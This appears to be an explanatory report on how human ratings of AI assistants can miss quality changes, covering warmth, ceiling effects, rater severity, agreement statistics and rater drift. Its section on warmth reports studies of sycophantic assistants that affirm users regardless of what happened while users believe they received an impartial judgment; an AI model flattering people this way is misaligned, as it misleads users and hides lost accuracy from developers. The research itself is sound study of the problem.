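Chen and colleagues found no detectable effect of speed on votes among answers that appeared gradually, although the site's designers had expected faster answers to gain votes. However, each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Visitors were voting between two answers, so their votes could not reflect a delay that affected both.

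Length is probably the best-known influence of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe it as the most prominent feature, other than accuracy, that affects human preferences. Its effect is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. Length may also have affected the results of other experiments. The refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested were one sentence long, and in Naveed and Fain's study only the objective version was instructed to be brief. Some of the dissatisfaction in both studies may have been with how little the chatbot wrote.

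A friendly manner can raise satisfaction even in a practical task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map using directions from a chatbot. About half used a friendly version that encouraged them, and the rest used a direct version that kept to the task. Both versions followed the same route. On a questionnaire scored from 19 to 133, satisfaction averaged 101.9 with the friendly version and 95.9 with the direct one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

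In this case the more popular version also worked better. Among people who used the friendly chatbot, 76% found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. Friendliness may not have been the reason, because the friendly version also repeated its directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks. A third group, who followed written directions without a chatbot, did best.

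Greater success at the task is unlikely to explain the rise in satisfaction, because Derner and colleagues never told participants whether they had picked the right building. Participants' ratings of how effectively the chatbot had helped them solve the task did not differ detectably between the two versions, despite the gap of 14 percentage points in success. Their ratings of the conversation did differ, but the question about help was closer to what the developer would want to know.

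### Is warmth part of quality?

For some requests, a higher rating for a warmer answer is clearly not a mistake, because people are entitled to value warmth. Someone who wants comfort after a bereavement is the best judge of whether a reply was comforting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed posts and comments about flattery and agreement from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation actively sought affirming replies and found them supportive. For them, an update that made the assistant colder would be a real drop in quality, and a fall in ratings would correctly indicate it.

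Warmth can also help an assistant do other jobs. Encouragement may keep a nervous beginner working on a problem, and someone who feels respected may be more willing to listen to a correction. The map task results fit this view but can't confirm it. If the warmer answer contains the same information and advice, there is little reason to call a preference for it an error.

The objection is much weaker when warmth changes what the answer says. A person who asks whether they were wrong to exclude a friend from a party is asking for a judgment. If the assistant would have said "you did nothing wrong" whatever had happened, they learn nothing about their conduct from its reply. Many people do not seem to realize this is happening. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest about as often as the other one. They apparently thought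 they had received an impartial opinion, so their higher ratings don't show that they knowingly chose comfort over an honest answer.

Users may also get what they ask for and be worse off. One person quoted by Noshin and colleagues had health anxiety and knew that looking up illnesses made it worse. ChatGPT gave them the figures they requested without question, and they felt trapped in the same cycle of worry. Others on the forum found ChatGPT's constant praise irritating and wanted a direct answer. We can't tell from these posts how common each reaction is, but given the range of reactions, one level of warmth is unlikely to suit everyone.

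One way to decide such cases is to ask whether the person would give the same rating after learning what the answer left out or got wrong. The bereaved user probably would, but the people who regretted sending messages Claude wrote for them probably would not, and neither would someone who praised a confident answer that turned out to be invented.

Even when users are right to value an assistant's warmth, that warmth makes a loss of accuracy harder to detect. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a false answer scored about 0.77 points lower than a correct one. If an assistant's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, average satisfaction would therefore fall by less than 0.08 points on a five-point scale. In the study by Naveed and Fain, the baseline version scored 0.64 points higher than the objective one, about eight times that drop. The two studies used different questions and tasks, so the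 comparison is rough. Still, a developer who made an assistant less accurate but slightly more agreeable in the same update could easily see its average rating rise.

For the same reason, ratings can fall when quality improves. If a developer corrected an assistant's habit of giving in to users, its answers would become more reliable, but some users would find it less pleasant and rate it lower, which would be a false alarm if the ratings were meant to track accuracy.

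## What happens when most answers already get top marks?

A rater who gives a good answer five out of five can't give a better one a higher score. This loss of information when most scores are at the top of a scale is called a ceiling effect. Health researchers check questionnaires for it because two patients with the highest possible score may still differ in how well they are. A common rule of thumb, from *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), is to flag a scale if more than 15% of people get the top score, or if more than 15% get the bottom score, which is called a floor effect.

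When most answers already get top marks, scores can still fall, but a decline in quality may not lower them. A five shows only that an answer met the rater's standard for a five, not how far it exceeded that standard, so an answer can get worse and still get a five.

Customer ratings are generally close to the top of the scale. Garver, a professor of marketing, cites 1992 research that found that satisfaction scores lean heavily towards the positive end and that the top score is often the most common. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged at least 4.5 stars out of five, and that an Uber driver who averaged 4.6 risked removal. Garg and Johari suggest that customers now give the top score to any acceptable experience and use the lower scores to distinguish between unacceptable ones.

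Ratings of AI assistants can be less crowded at the top. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed active users, mostly from online technology communities, in late 2025. The share who were "extremely satisfied" was 27.3% for ChatGPT, 24.4% for Claude and 17.5% for DeepSeek. All three shares exceed the 15% threshold, but the average scores were about 3.8 out of five, leaving plenty of room for them to fall.

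### How a ceiling shrinks a drop

Suppose raters' impressions of an assistant's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raters turn each impression into a score from 1 to 5 using four cut-offs, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so any impression above 1.5 earns a five. A bad update lowers every impression by 0.3. The table shows how this changes the scores of three assistants with different starting averages.

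| Average impression before the update | Share of fives, before and after | Mean score, before and after | Fall in points | Fall relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7%, 4% | 3.00, 2.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 69%, 58% | 4.62, 4.45 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 93%, 88% | 4.93, 4.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The last column divides the fall by the standard deviation of the scores before the update. The mean score falls little more than half as far for the assistant that starts at 2 as for the one that starts at 0. But its scores also vary less, so the fall is almost as easy to distinguish from chance variation. A developer who investigates only when the mean drops by at least 0.2 points would miss it. The developer could catch it by setting the threshold relative to the usual variation in scores, or by watching the share of fives, which falls by 11 percentage points.

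With a starting average of 3, the ceiling also makes each rating less informative. The fall in the average score, relative to the spread, is about a third smaller than it would be if scores weren't crowded at the top, and scores vary more after the update. The developer would therefore need nearly three times as many ratings to detect the drop equally reliably.

The 15% rule is a poor guide to this loss. If 15% of scores in the example were fives, the mean would still fall by 0.29 points. With 27% fives, the share Awan and colleagues found for ChatGPT, it would fall by about 0.27. A ceiling would therefore hide little of such a decline in satisfaction among the users they surveyed.

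The example assumes that every answer gets slightly worse. An update might instead ruin a few answers and leave the rest unchanged. If 5% of answers dropped to a rating of one, the mean score would fall by about 0.2 points for the assistant that averaged 4.93, but by only 0.1 for the one that averaged 3.00. When most answers already get top marks, average ratings can therefore reveal rare, obvious failures well but barely change when answers generally decline from excellent to adequate.

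### Why two models get the same score

When two models or versions tie, the scale may be too limited to distinguish them, the tasks may be too easy to reveal a difference, or they may be equally good. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, found such a tie when they had eleven models write subject lines for emails to a German counselling service. People often head these emails "Help" or "Problem", so counsellors struggle to see which are urgent. Counselling professionals wrote 23 realistic email threads, and each model described the client's concern in at most six words. Five counselling professionals and four AI systems sorted the subject lines into Good, Fair and Poor, then ranked the lines within each group.

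GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo both received 73% Good ratings. GPT-4o did slightly better in the rankings, with an average position of 3.21 out of 11, compared with 3.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo and tracked only the share of Good ratings would have seen no change.

More than a quarter of both models' ratings were Fair or Poor, so the scale still had room for higher ratings. But the Good category was broad enough that assessors could still rank the subject lines within it. The task may also have been too easy to reveal GPT-4o's advantages, because six words leave little room to improve on an accurate summary.

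The two models may also be equally good at this task. Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only the subject lines that at least six of the nine assessors put in the same category. That left 15 by GPT-4o and 11 by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a difference of a quarter of a place could easily be due to chance. They concluded that the ceiling affected only the best models and that the three categories were enough for most practical decisions.

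A much larger comparison found a tie near the bottom of the scale. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people each put 62 questions to ten AI systems and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched a reference answer written by experts. Eight of the systems averaged between 1.8 and 1.9, while Claude and Gemini averaged about 3.

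The researchers tested whether the eight systems were equivalent, which requires more evidence than failing to find a difference. They first set 0.2 points on the five-point scale as the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then tested whether they could rule out a larger one between each pair of systems. They could for all 28 pairs, and for 24 of them with a stricter limit of 0.12 points.

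Aledhari and colleagues call this cluster a ceiling because they report how far answers deviated from the reference, so higher figures mean worse answers. On the rating scale, the cluster is near the floor. A decline is harder to detect there than near the ceiling, because scores near 1 have little room to fall. In the worked example, an assistant with a mean score of 1.85 would lose about 0.22 points after the bad update, instead of 0.29. This much crowding could hide small differences between the eight systems, but probably not large ones.

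The questions were clearly not too easy. If anything, the scoring was too strict, because each question had a single reference answer and a correct response that took another approach could get a low mark. The eight systems' answers may therefore differ in accuracy even if they are equally unlike the references. The systems tended to do badly on the same questions, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was. That could mean the systems really are similar, or that their answers departed from the references in similar ways. ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-5.2, so a tie between them was to be expected, and their average ratings differed by only 0.02 points.

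The survey by Awan and colleagues is weaker evidence that the models it compared were equal. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had average satisfaction scores between 3.78 and 3.80, with no significant differences among them. But only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's average ran from 3.50 to 4.10. Awan and colleagues could not rule out that the five-point scale had compressed real differences, and with so few ratings, chance could also have hidden a difference.

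### Finer scales and new labels

Adding more points to the scale, an obvious response to crowding at the top, did not make scores more reliable in one study. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students to score the same 150 items, including chatbot answers and summaries, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The reliability of the group's average scores was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, where 1 is perfect.

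But the students could use fractions on all three scales, so anyone torn between 4 and 5 could already give 4.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a 100-point scale is better than one with only five whole numbers. It also measured the ratings' reliability rather than their sensitivity to a drop in quality.

Adding points to a rating scale helps only if raters use them. In the translation experiment by Freitag and colleagues, crowdworkers had the same scale as the professionals but used a much narrower range of it to rate the German machine translations.

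Dividing a scale more finely also doesn't separate the answers at the very top if raters keep the same bar for a perfect score. In the most crowded case in the worked example, 93% of impressions would still earn one. Raising the bar would help more. If raters moved all four cut-offs up by 2, the same drop in quality would lower the mean score by 0.26 points instead of 0.06.

Garg and Johari found that changing the labels on a rating scale can make people choose the top rating less often. They analyzed a 90-day experiment on an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. The marketplace randomly assigned clients to rate freelancers after each job either from 0 to 5 or by choosing one of six descriptions. One set of descriptions ran from "Terrible" through "Good" and "Great" to "Best possible freelancer!" On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, but on the verbal scales no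 more than 35.8% were in the top category.

The verbal ratings also better predicted whether clients would rehire a freelancer. Clients who gave a five were 1.18 times as likely as the average client to rehire the freelancer during the experiment, while those who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. Clients who gave less than a five almost never rehired the freelancer, so the numeric scale did separate unacceptable from acceptable work. The verbal scales also distinguished among acceptable freelancers, and a developer would need such distinctions to notice a drop from excellent to adequate.

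This evidence is about differences between freelancers, not changes in one product over time. Some clients may also have inflated numeric scores to avoid harming a freelancer's prospects. People who rate a chatbot have less reason to do that, so new labels might change their scores less.

A scale that spreads out the scores won't necessarily detect a drop in quality. Garver asked 105 young people to rate their main streaming service on several scales. On the Net Promoter question, which asks how likely a customer is to recommend a product, 35.2% gave the top score. On a new scale that ran from "worst ever" to "best ever", only 1.0% did. Garver considered the new scale better because it produced lower averages, fewer top scores and a more even spread. But a scale could meet all three criteria if people answered it at random. To show that the new scale detects a decline, a researcher would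 have to vary the quality of the service and check that the scores changed with it.

### Harder prompts

When health questionnaires have a ceiling, researchers often add harder questions, such as whether a person can run a mile and not just climb the stairs. A developer can similarly have raters judge answers to harder prompts. In the worked example, if harder prompts lowered the average impression from 3 to 0, the same drop in quality would lower ratings by about five times as many points. Harder prompts can also reveal differences between models, since two models may summarize a short email equally well but differ when they have to reconcile three contradictory reports.

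Difficult prompts can also make answers harder to rate. Li and colleagues point out that when a question requires specialized knowledge, human scores may reflect the raters' uncertainty. Raters who cannot recognize a subtle legal error may give the answer full marks, even on a demanding prompt. Prompts can also be too hard to show a drop in quality, because if an assistant already fails most of them, its scores have little room to fall.

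The choice of prompts also determines which declines a developer can see. If an update leaves an assistant's advanced mathematics intact but makes it ignore simple formatting instructions, a test made up only of hard problems could miss a change that annoys users every day. Developers also can't choose what users ask, so if most people use an assistant for easy tasks, user ratings may stay near the maximum even if the developer has a harder test for its paid raters.

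## How much do raters differ from one another and from themselves?

Two raters can see the same faults in an answer and still score it differently, because one gives fives freely and the other rarely does. The same rater can also score one answer differently on two occasions. This random variation makes a drop in quality harder to detect. Lasting differences between raters can be a bigger problem, because the average rating may change when the raters change, even if the answers stay the same.

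### Habits of scoring

A response style is a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever they are rating. People with an agreeing style tend to agree with any statement, those with an extreme style favor the ends of the scale, and those with a middle style favor its midpoint.

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report in *Response Styles in Survey Research* that people agree more, use the ends of the scale more and use the midpoint less in telephone surveys than on the web, on paper or face to face. People answering in a second language agree less, avoid the ends and choose the midpoint more often. A company that translated its rating form from English into Polish might therefore see Polish users' scores move towards the ends of the scale, even though the assistant had not changed.

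Response styles can also make unrelated opinions seem connected. In one study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, the correlation between people's concern for their health and ethnocentrism was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles. Surveys about AI often also ask how far people agree with a series of statements, such as that an assistant is helpful, trustworthy and enjoyable. People who agree with every statement will make these qualities seem related.

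These habits seem to last. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite evidence that people's response styles are stable over a year, and that the tendency to agree is stable over four years. In *Response style behavior*, Kieruj and Moors (2013) found a tendency to choose the ends of the scale at every scale length they tried, and it was fairly stable from one questionnaire to another. They found only weak evidence of a tendency to agree. Other researchers found that people chose the ends less often when scales had more points or a label on every point, so changing the scale may reduce this tendency without removing it.

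A rater's severity is how low their scores are, on average, compared with those of others judging the same material. Examinations provide good evidence about severity because several people score the same work under common rules. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) studied the 29 people who scored the writing section of a German test for foreign university applicants. All were experienced teachers whom the test's organizers had trained and regularly monitored. Two of them scored each essay independently.

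The raters still differed widely in severity. The most lenient rater's odds of giving the same essay the higher of two neighboring levels were about 70 times the most severe rater's. Eckes calculated that adjusting for severity would have changed the final level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking. One candidate averaged 4.33 from two raters of above-average severity and received the middle level, while another averaged 4.50 from two very lenient raters and received the top level. Adjustment would have raised the first candidate's score to 4.65 and lowered the second's to 4.03, swapping their levels.

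A rater's severity also depended on the writing criterion. In 38% of rater-criterion pairs, the scores were noticeably higher or lower than expected from the rater's general severity. The same person might be strict about grammar but forgiving about whether the essay met the task's requirements.

Eckes cites a review of 79 studies in which differences between raters accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in ratings. The share rose to 49% for judgments that required more inference, such as a global rating of achievement. Rating overall satisfaction with an assistant is probably similar to that kind of judgment.

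Rater effects may be less of a problem for large testing organizations. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) cites research that found few large rater effects in big pools of highly trained career raters. It warns that AI developers often rely on crowdworkers or temporary annotators, who may be fewer, less well trained and less motivated, so a handful of unusual raters can affect the results more.

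A halo effect occurs when a general impression influences a person's ratings of separate qualities. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues may have shown one when they marked off-topic answers as factually wrong. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides some evidence from speaking tests. About 80 trained raters had scored recordings of English learners on ten qualities. Uehara built a measure of fluency from the learners' pauses, their speed and how confidently software recognized their words. This measure correlated at 0.77 with the raters' fluency scores, but also at 0.69 with their logic scores.

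Some of this overlap is probably real, since people who speak English more fluently may also argue better in it. But when Uehara controlled for the overall score of each speech, the correlation between the timing of the words and the fluency scores was still 0.44, while the correlation with the logic scores fell to −0.17. The logic scores had apparently followed the general standard of the speech rather than the timing of the words. Either a halo effect or general proficiency would produce this pattern.

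A halo makes detailed rating forms less informative to a developer than they look. If an update makes an assistant curt, its scores for accuracy may fall along with its scores for tone. Sunkavalli (2026) halved the halo in AI graders' essay scores by having them score each quality in a separate request (*LLM Judges as Raters*). This method may work less well with people, who remember the essay from one question to the next.

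### When the raters change

Suppose half of an assistant's raters are lenient and give an average score of 4.6, while the other half are strict and give an average of 4.0. The mean is 4.30. The company then enters a new market or hires raters through a different agency, and strict raters now make up 70% of the total. The mean falls to 4.18 (0.3 × 4.6 + 0.7 × 4.0), even though the answers are as good as before and neither group has changed how it scores them.

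A fall of 0.12 points could easily prompt an investigation. Judging by the gap in satisfaction that Nahar and colleagues found between correct and false answers, an assistant would have to get about 16 more answers in every hundred wrong to cause a fall that large. The reverse change in raters could hide a real decline, because if the share of strict raters fell from 70% to 50% while the assistant made those extra mistakes, the mean rating would hardly move.

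Collecting more ratings would make the developer surer that the mean had fallen, but would not show why.

If the developer can tell the two groups apart, they can remove the false alarm by comparing each group's scores across months or by giving each group a fixed weight, because each group's average is the same in both months. This assumes that each group keeps a constant standard, which may not hold over many months. It also requires earlier scores from the same kinds of people. If a new group gives an average of 4.0, its raters may be strict, or they may have received worse answers. To find out which, the developer needs new and old raters to judge some of the same answers.

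### Separating the rater from the answer

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in research on examinations, uses this overlap to estimate the quality of each answer and the severity of each rater at the same time. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, describe several versions of it and the questions about raters that each can help to answer. A common version predicts how likely a rater is to give a certain score, *k*, instead of the score just below it:

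log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) | The logarithm of the odds of the higher score against the lower one; zero means that they are equally likely |
| *θ* (theta) | The quality of the answer |
| *δ* (delta) | How hard it is to score well on this criterion, such as accuracy or coherence |
| *ρ* (rho) | The severity of the rater |
| *τ*ₖ (tau) | The height of the step from the lower score to the higher one |

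Suppose an answer has a quality of 2.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the step from a four to a five is 1.0. For a rater of average severity, *ρ* is zero and the right-hand side is 0.5. If this rater gives the answer a four or a five, it will be a five 62% of the time. For a strict rater with a *ρ* of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the same answer will get the five 38% of the time. The essay raters in the German test differed in severity by up to 4.26 of these units, which produces the 70-fold difference in odds.

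Researchers know only the scores and estimate the other terms from them. If one rater gives lower scores than colleagues do to the same answers, the estimate of that rater's severity rises, and the low scores count less against the answers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to summaries of news articles that OpenAI had used in earlier research. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also estimated separate step heights for each rater, which can reveal a middle style. A rater who rarely leaves the middle of the scale will have unusually high steps up to the highest scores.

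Most raters had a severity near the average, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. The AI model with the highest raw average was trained on written examples. After adjustment for the differences between raters, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both that model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked weak because their raters were harsh or kept to the middle of the scale.

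There are two reasons to be cautious about the new order. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which should have given every system a similar mix of raters, so differences between raters should have had little effect on the order. Second, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit a separate model for each system because they could not estimate a single model that included the systems as a term. Estimates from separate models do not necessarily share a zero point, so comparing them across systems is risky. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept, and it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence of which summaries were best.

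Even a well-fitted model leaves much of the variation in ratings unexplained. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. The model accounted for the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion, but its predictions were still typically off by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Adjusting for severity can correct a rater's general tendency to score high or low, but not raters' many disagreements over particular summaries.

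The model also requires enough overlap in who rates which answers. If one group rated only last month's answers and another group rated only this month's, no calculation can separate stricter raters from worse answers. Ordinary thumbs ratings are especially hard to adjust because users rate their own conversations and seldom judge the same answer as anyone else.

### Agreement and chance

Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often two people judge the same answer the same way. A high percentage can be misleading when one judgment is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each flag a random 5% of answers as wrong without reading them. They will both flag the same 0.25% of answers and both pass the same 90.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%.

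Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the two random raters get 0. If they read the answers and agreed on 95% of them, still flagging 5% each, kappa would be (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or 0.47. This is a fairer description than 95%, because each rater would have flagged only half of the answers that the other flagged.

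When raters must choose the better of two answers, with no ties allowed, they agree about half the time by chance, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Agreement of 75% on preference judgments can therefore show more consistency between raters than 90.5% agreement on rare errors.

Researchers often measure agreement between scores on a scale with a weighted kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish calculated it for 371 of the summaries that at least two people had rated.

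| Quality rated from 1 to 7 | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

The two raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but their scores differed by at least two points 22.6% of the time. That is a lot of disagreement on a question that should have been fairly objective, since raters only had to compare the summary with the article.

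Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to scores clustering at the top of the scale. When most summaries get a seven, two raters will often match by chance, so kappa discounts much of their agreement. The same raters might therefore reach a higher kappa on a batch with more bad summaries, because clear failures are easier to agree on. A change in kappa from one month to the next could mean that the answers changed, even if the raters did not.

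Correlation, another common measure of agreement, does not measure differences in severity. Sunkavalli had 12 AI graders score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each grader's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest grader's average score was 219 points below the most lenient's on a 1,000-point scale. If a developer replaced the most lenient grader with the harshest, average scores would fall by about a fifth of the scale, with little change in the correlation with human scores.

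### The same person on two occasions

Some of the disagreement between people comes from inconsistency in each person's own ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, participants scored the chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and some rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

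Some of the differences were very large. One participant scored the same standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct answer about the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave an identical reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the reply was open to more than one reasonable view. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as when one person gave a reply that only repeated the user's message a 1 one time and a 47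 another.

The researchers assigned causes based on their own reading of each case. The conversation before a reply may also have differed, and a reply that suits one conversation can be wrong for another. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

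In PluriHarms, this inconsistency did not cancel out over many ratings, as purely random inconsistency mostly would. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Excluding the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who introduced a consistency check halfway through the year could therefore see average ratings jump even if no rater had changed their mind.

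People may also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. *Peering Through Preferences*, a 2023 paper on human feedback, describes a way to measure this. Researchers collect separate scores for two answers to the same prompt and a direct judgment of which is better. They then rank the answers by score, treating equal scores as a tie, and count how often that ranking matches the direct judgment.

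A mismatch between a rater's scores and preferences can be harmless. A rater who gives both answers a four and then prefers the second may have noticed a slight difference that the scale was too coarse to record. A rater who gives the first answer a five and the second a four, then prefers the second, is more troubling. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that psychologists documented such reversals as early as 1971. People may weigh things differently when scoring than when choosing, so if a developer switches from scores to preferences, a change in the results may reflect the new question rather than a change in quality.

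### Averaging over raters

Averaging several people's scores removes much of the random variation. In the speaking-test data that Uehara analyzed, the average correlation between two raters' fluency scores was only 0.39. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37, so well under half of their variation reflected differences that raters in general perceived between the speeches. The average score from about 80 raters had a reliability of 0.98.

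The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two figures. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to Uehara's figure for a single rater.

| Raters for each speech | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.98 |

Averaging the scores of seven raters gives a reliability above 0.8, and nine more raters raise it by only about 0.1. But the speeches differed a great deal, with average fluency scores from 1.7 to 8.6 out of 10. If the answers a developer wants to compare are more alike than the speeches were, each rater will be less reliable at telling them apart. If a single rater's reliability were 0.2, it would take 16 raters to reach 0.8.

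The calculation also assumes that the same people score every speech, so that a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally. If a different small group rates each answer, some answers will get harsher raters than others, and the developer will need more raters to reach the same reliability.

The extra scores should come from different people. Asking one rater to score an answer seven times would average out some of that person's inconsistency, but not their harshness or leniency. Sunkavalli similarly found that averaging repeated scores from the same AI grader did not make them more accurate, even though the average of two scores was already highly consistent.

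The choice of raters also matters. Cong and colleagues compared human estimates of the summaries' quality with estimates from a panel of seven larger AI judges. The correlation was 0.41 with all eight people (three experts and five crowdworkers) and 0.69 with only the three experts. This suggests that adding the crowdworkers changed what the ratings measured as well as how precisely they measured it. It does not prove that the experts were right, because the AI judges could also be wrong.

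### Why agreement is not accuracy

A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether raters are picking the better answers. If two raters working independently each pick the better of two answers 85% of the time, they will agree on about 75% of the pairs. Their agreement rate would be the same if they each picked the worse answer 85% of the time, perhaps because it sounded more confident.

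Raters can agree with one another because they miss the same errors. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, so when such an answer contained an error, two of them would usually have agreed because neither noticed it. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared errors, so two raters who always catch broken formatting and never catch an invented court case can have a kappa of 1. Averaging the ratings of seven such raters would not reveal the invented case either.

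AI raters can also agree closely on a scale whose points do not mean what its designers intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about how hateful various online comments were. The models agreed closely on the question about violence, scoring 0.76 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement. But a Rasch analysis showed that the question's five options did not work as an ordered scale. Each higher option should require a more hateful comment, yet the estimated steps were out of order.

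Raters can disagree even when none of them is rating badly. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them might give the same answer the same score every time, so a test of self-consistency would not reveal the difference. Clearer instructions could bring the scores together if the developer had one of these meanings in mind, but would only hide the disagreement if people simply want different things from an assistant.

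Differences in taste can hide a decline that matters to many users. Suppose half of an assistant's users like detailed answers and half like short ones, and an update makes the answers shorter. The first group's average rating falls from 4.5 to 3.9, while the second group's rises from 3.9 to 4.5. The overall mean stays at 4.2, however many ratings the developer collects. The developer would have to look at the two groups separately to see that the assistant had become worse for half of its users.

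## Do raters hold the same standard over time?

Even if a developer keeps the same raters, they can become stricter or more lenient, which changes their average ratings. This is called rater drift. To measure it, a researcher needs people to keep judging something that stays the same. Arena kept old models on its site for months while adding better ones, so its votes are the best evidence about drift in ratings of AI.

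In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 comparing pairs of fixed model versions. Some were dated versions that a company sold as unchanging, such as the March 2023 GPT-4, and others were open models released as a single finished file for anyone to download. The researchers excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different models at different times. The votes were blind, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

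### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. These votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. Few pairs stayed on the site throughout, so Chen and colleagues estimated the trend from many overlapping pairs. Most of the votes (92%) came from 2024.

A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

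Preferences between the two answers were steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. The data are consistent with a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. The votes from those months were few and covered a small set of early models, so the evidence for a stable ranking applies only to 2024.

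Voters can become harsher without changing which answers they prefer, because they reject both answers only when the better one falls below their threshold. Suppose two voters both rate the first answer 6 out of 10 and the second 7. If one voter's threshold is 5 and the other's is 8, the first voter picks the second answer and the other rejects both.

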